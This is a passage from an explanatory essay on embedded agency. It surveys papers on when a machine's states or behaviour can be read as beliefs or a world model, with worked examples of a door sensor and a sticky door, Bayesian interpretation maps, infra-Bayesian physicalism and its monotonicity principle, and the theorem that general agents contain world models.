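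Of the argument's four parts, the one about goals is the strongest, because it rests on the mathematical fact that the same behaviour can fit more than one goal. The part about adaptation shows mainly that "adaptive" is ambiguous. Once someone specifies which changes count as adaptation, anybody can check whether the thermostat makes them.

Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than their argument needs. Speed depends on a reference frame too, but it isn't a matter of opinion. A sleeping passenger is at rest relative to the train and travels at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and a simple rule converts one figure into the other. Agency has no such rule yet, but some frames are clearly more useful than others. Saying that a thermostat is trying to keep the room at 20 degrees lets us predict that it will turn the heating on when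 someone opens a window in January. Saying that a rock is trying to roll downhill doesn't help us predict anything we didn't already know from the slope. Abel and colleagues mention usefulness, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's standard, as one possible way of choosing a frame, but leave the question open.

### Reading beliefs from a machine's states

*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) sets out when an outsider who has chosen a boundary may say that a physical state of the system inside it stands for a belief. She needs an interpretation map, ψ, which assigns to each state of the system a set of probabilities about something hidden from it. She also needs a model of how that hidden thing changes and what signals it sends to the system. The map and the model must fit together so that the beliefs change by Bayes' law whenever the system changes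 state.

Let the machine be in state *y*, receive the signal *s* and move to state *y*′. For every condition *h* that the hidden thing could be in, the rule is

P(*h*, *s* | *y*) = P(*s* | *y*) · ψ(*h* | *y*′).

The left side is the probability, according to the beliefs in state *y*, that the next signal will be *s* and the hidden thing will then be in condition *h*. The first term on the right is the probability of the signal alone, and the second is the new belief.

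Take a robot with a memory cell that always stores the latest signal from a door sensor. The cell has two states, 1 and 0. An outsider could interpret it in any of these ways:

| What the sensor is like, according to the model | What state 1 means | What state 0 means |
|---|---|---|
| It is always right | The door is certainly open | The door is certainly shut |
| It is right 80 per cent of the time | The door is 80 per cent likely to be open | The door is 20 per cent likely to be open |
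| It is wired backwards | The door is certainly shut | The door is certainly open |

The second interpretation also needs the assumption that at each moment the door is equally likely to be open or shut, whatever its state before. The probability of an open door and a signal of 1 is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the probability of a signal of 1 is 0.5. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.8, as the rule requires. All three interpretations obey the rule exactly, and the cell is the same in each.

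Some interpretations can still be ruled out. Suppose someone says that state 1 means "80 per cent likely to be open", that the sensor is right 80 per cent of the time, and that the door never moves. By Bayes' law, a second signal of 1 should raise the probability to 94 per cent. But the cell is still in state 1, which is supposed to mean 80 per cent. The outsider can therefore tell from the way the cell works that this interpretation is wrong.

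Virgo and colleagues give a similar example with more states. A machine counts how many more heads than tails it has received. We can interpret it as deciding whether a coin lands heads 75 or 25 per cent of the time, starting from even odds. Each extra head triples the odds in favour of 75, so a count of 2 means odds of nine to one, or a probability of 90 per cent. But we can equally interpret the same machine as deciding between 60 and 40 per cent. A count of 2 then means odds of 2.25 to one in favour of 60, or a probability of about 69 per cent.

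### Trivial interpretations

Every system has at least one interpretation, because we can always treat its signals as uninformative and its beliefs as fixed. We could say, for instance, that a rock always believes there is a 50 per cent chance of life on Mars. Bayes' law permits this if nothing that happens to the rock is evidence about Mars. So having an interpretation doesn't show that a system is a knower. The describer has to require a non-trivial interpretation, in which different states stand for different beliefs.

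But this requirement is too strict for real machines. Virgo and colleagues prove that if a machine with finitely many states can move from any state to any other on any signal, however improbably, it has only trivial interpretations. Real memory cells sometimes store the wrong value. If the robot's cell has even a one-in-a-trillion chance of doing so, its two states can't stand for different beliefs, even though the robot relies on them. Virgo and colleagues expect that someone could write similar rules for approximate rather than exact reasoning.

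The rule also allows a machine to believe anything after it gets a signal that its supposed beliefs had ruled out completely. A machine could therefore count as a consistent reasoner even if those beliefs had ruled out every signal it ever received.

Virgo and colleagues accept that a machine's workings can't settle which interpretation is correct. They suggest that its history might, for instance if its designer intended one of them or if evolution selected for it. The truth of the beliefs also plays no part in the theory, since the interpretation depends only on the machine. In control theory, having a model means something different for a machine. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) connects that meaning to interpretation maps, and calls the connection somewhat surprising because the two kinds of model look so different.

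### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

An interpretation map connects a physical state to a belief, and an agent trying to find itself in its own model of the world needs something similar, the bridging hypothesis that Demski and Garrabrant gave to Emmy. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) tried to do without one. They argue that bridging hypotheses distort an agent's idea of what is simple. For a robot, "every pixel goes black" is a short description. The hypothesis that the laws of nature change when every pixel goes black is therefore only slightly longer than ordinary physics, and the robot has to take seriously the possibility that covering its camera will change those laws. Describing the same event in terms of physics would take much longer, because the description would have to specify one particular lens among all the matter in the world.

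In their theory, a hypothesis is a joint belief about the physical state of the universe and the output of every program. It has no special place for the agent. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform identifies which programs the universe runs. Roughly, it tests whether the physical state would have been different if a program's output had been different. Suppose a program outputs 1 or 0, and a bulb is lit with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. The two probabilities differ by 0.7, so there is at least a 70 per cent chance that the universe runs the program. The agent finds itself by working out which inputs the universe runs the agent's code on.

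The test works only if the agent is uncertain about the output. Nobody can say what the bulb would do if 2 + 2 were 5, and Kosoy remarks that in effect every universe runs 2 + 2. The theory therefore needs partial hypotheses, which can leave the output unspecified.

The test can also show only that the universe runs a program, never that it doesn't, because a closer look at the physics might always reveal the program running on some smaller scale. Suppose that an agent hates a certain computation, such as a simulation of someone in pain. The agent can never rule out that the universe is running that computation, and because it plans for the worst case, it has to assume that the computation is running whatever the agent does. Its hatred therefore never affects its choices. As a result, the theory can represent only agents that never object to more computation, a restriction that Kosoy and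 Appel call the monotonicity principle.

Kosoy illustrates it with a selfish agent that cares only about being in a red room and being in a green room. The agent must rank having neither experience as the worst outcome and having both as the best. More generally, death is always the worst outcome for a selfish agent, extra copies of itself can never be bad for it, and every world is at least as good as no world at all.

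One reader objected that people can easily imagine things worse than death. In a later review of the work, Kosoy called this apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and said that every solution she knew of required accepting something strange. She and Appel had offered several replies:

- People may not be perfect physicalists, since our ancestors didn't need to be.
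- The theory may contain a mistake, although the obvious way to remove the principle seems to damage the agent's ability to learn.
- No agent has died before, so it can never be certain that death is the end, and it may therefore rank death above the worst outcome.
- We may simply have to accept the consequences.

The third reply doesn't seem to describe real people. Someone who would rather die than be tortured for years need not hope for an afterlife. The first reply is more plausible, but it means the theory doesn't yet cover the only things everyone agrees are knowers.

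An outsider who already has an agent's program can use infra-Bayesian physicalism to work out how likely it is that the universe runs that program, but not to identify which of the programs the universe runs are knowers. Kosoy and Appel do define a measure of a program's intelligence, based on how rarely a random policy would do at least as well. If one policy in 1,024 would, the program scores 10 bits. But the score depends on how the random policies are picked, on the prior and on what counts as a loss, so it is relative to a frame in much the way that Abel and colleagues describe.

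The theory offers an unusual answer to Lewis's puzzle of the two gods. Neither god can learn from the theory which mountain he is on, but if both run the same program on the same input, neither has a selfish reason to care. Under the theory, a selfish agent cares whether the universe runs his program, not where it runs.

### Recovering a model from behaviour

The memory cell showed that a machine's states alone reveal little about its beliefs, but its behaviour can reveal much more. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that an intelligent machine doesn't need a model of the world, because the world is its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) challenged this view in *General agents contain world models* by proving that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, an outsider can work out from the agent's behaviour how its environment responds to its actions.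 Richens and Abel also worked on the paper about reference frames.

The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. The agent has at least two possible actions, and can get from any state to any other.
- Each action has fixed probabilities of leading from one state to another, and these never change.
- A goal is a series of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between several such series.
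- Whatever the goal, the agent's chance of achieving it is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1, for instance, the agent succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as a perfect agent would.
- The agent doesn't choose at random.

The proof works by offering the agent what are in effect bets. Suppose that a robot can push a sticky door, which opens 30 per cent of the time. An outsider who doesn't know this figure can find it from the robot's choices:

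1. She tells the robot to push the door on ten separate occasions. First it must press one of two buttons. If it presses green, it succeeds if the door opens at most *r* times. If it presses red, it succeeds if the door opens more than *r* times.
2. She starts with *r* = 2. The chance of at most two openings is about 38 per cent, so a perfect agent presses red.
3. She then tries *r* = 3. The chance of at most three openings is about 65 per cent, so a perfect agent presses green.
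4. The switch tells her that the door is more likely than not to open at least three times, and more likely than not to open at most three times. This is true only if it opens between about 26 and 35 per cent of the time.

More pushes narrow the range. An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, which widens it. If P is the true probability and P̂ is the outsider's estimate, the theorem guarantees that

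|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

These are some examples:

| True probability | Longest series of sub-goals, *n* | Shortfall, δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 101 | 0 | 0.065 |
| 0.3 | 101 | 0.5 | 0.092 |
| 0.3 | 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.065 |
| 0.001 | 101 | 0 | 0.0045 |

The third row shows that an agent can be quite bad at its goals and still reveal a lot, provided the goals are long. In the last row, the possible error is more than four times the probability, so an agent can do well without knowing whether a very rare event happens at all.

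A second theorem shows that if an agent pursues only immediate results, its behaviour puts no useful limits on any of the probabilities. If such a robot pushes the door, the outsider learns only that pushing works at least as well as pulling, which could be true if pushing always works or if neither ever does.

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of their procedure on agents in a small, randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals of every length, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. Even so, the average error was low. It fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents learned to handle longer goals, so an agent that could handle goals four times as long gave about half the error. The theorem applies only to agents that can see the whole state of their environment, which no embedded agent can do. *General Agents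 Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend the result to agents that see only part of their environment.

The outsider has to know what the robot would do for goals that nobody gave it. A film of its life would not show this, so she needs to question it many times or run copies of it. She also has to decide in advance what counts as a state, an action and a goal. The proof treats the agent as separate from its environment (dualistic), since the environment's probabilities cover what follows each action but not which action the agent will choose. So the theorem shows that a capable agent's behaviour encodes a model of its surroundings, but not that it encodes a model of the agent itself.

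### Whose beliefs are they?

A sceptic could say that none of these methods reveals what a machine believes, because the outsider chooses the boundary and the interpretation, and so projects her own beliefs onto the machine. Polanyi similarly thought that a machine's symbols mean something only to the people who use them.

This is a strong reply in the case of the memory cell, where three incompatible interpretations fit equally well. It also works against an older way of inferring beliefs from choices. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that if a person's choices obey certain rules of rationality, we can describe that person as maximising expected value according to some set of beliefs. But Richens and colleagues point out that we might also fit beliefs and desires to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing.

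Their own theorem is harder to dismiss in this way. Two outsiders who agree on the states, actions and goals will get nearly the same figure for the door, and it will be nearly right. Neither can make it 80 per cent by choosing a different interpretation. But the theorem is about information, and doesn't show that the robot believes anything. Tree rings carry accurate information about past summers, and we don't usually say that trees have beliefs about the weather. Richens and colleagues claim only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows.

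They also describe a variant that comes closer to belief. The outsider assumes that the agent has a model and does nearly as well as possible according to that model, rather than in the real world. The same procedure then recovers the agent's own model, whether or not it is true. Suppose that the robot learned about doors in a building where they opened 30 per cent of the time, and someone moves it to a building where they open 60 per cent of the time. Until it learns about the new doors, its bets will still imply a probability of about 30 per cent. An outsider who knows how often the new doors open can see that the robot is wrong, and can predict that it will go the long way round to avoid them.

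The 30 per cent can't be the outsider's own belief, because she believes the figure is 60. She contributes the assumption that the robot has a model at all, and the vocabulary of doors and pushes in which she describes it. Polanyi's physiologist contributes something similar when he says that the man sees a red ball two metres away. He has chosen to talk about balls and distances instead of nerve cells, but if the man reaches for something one metre away, the physiologist is wrong about the man.
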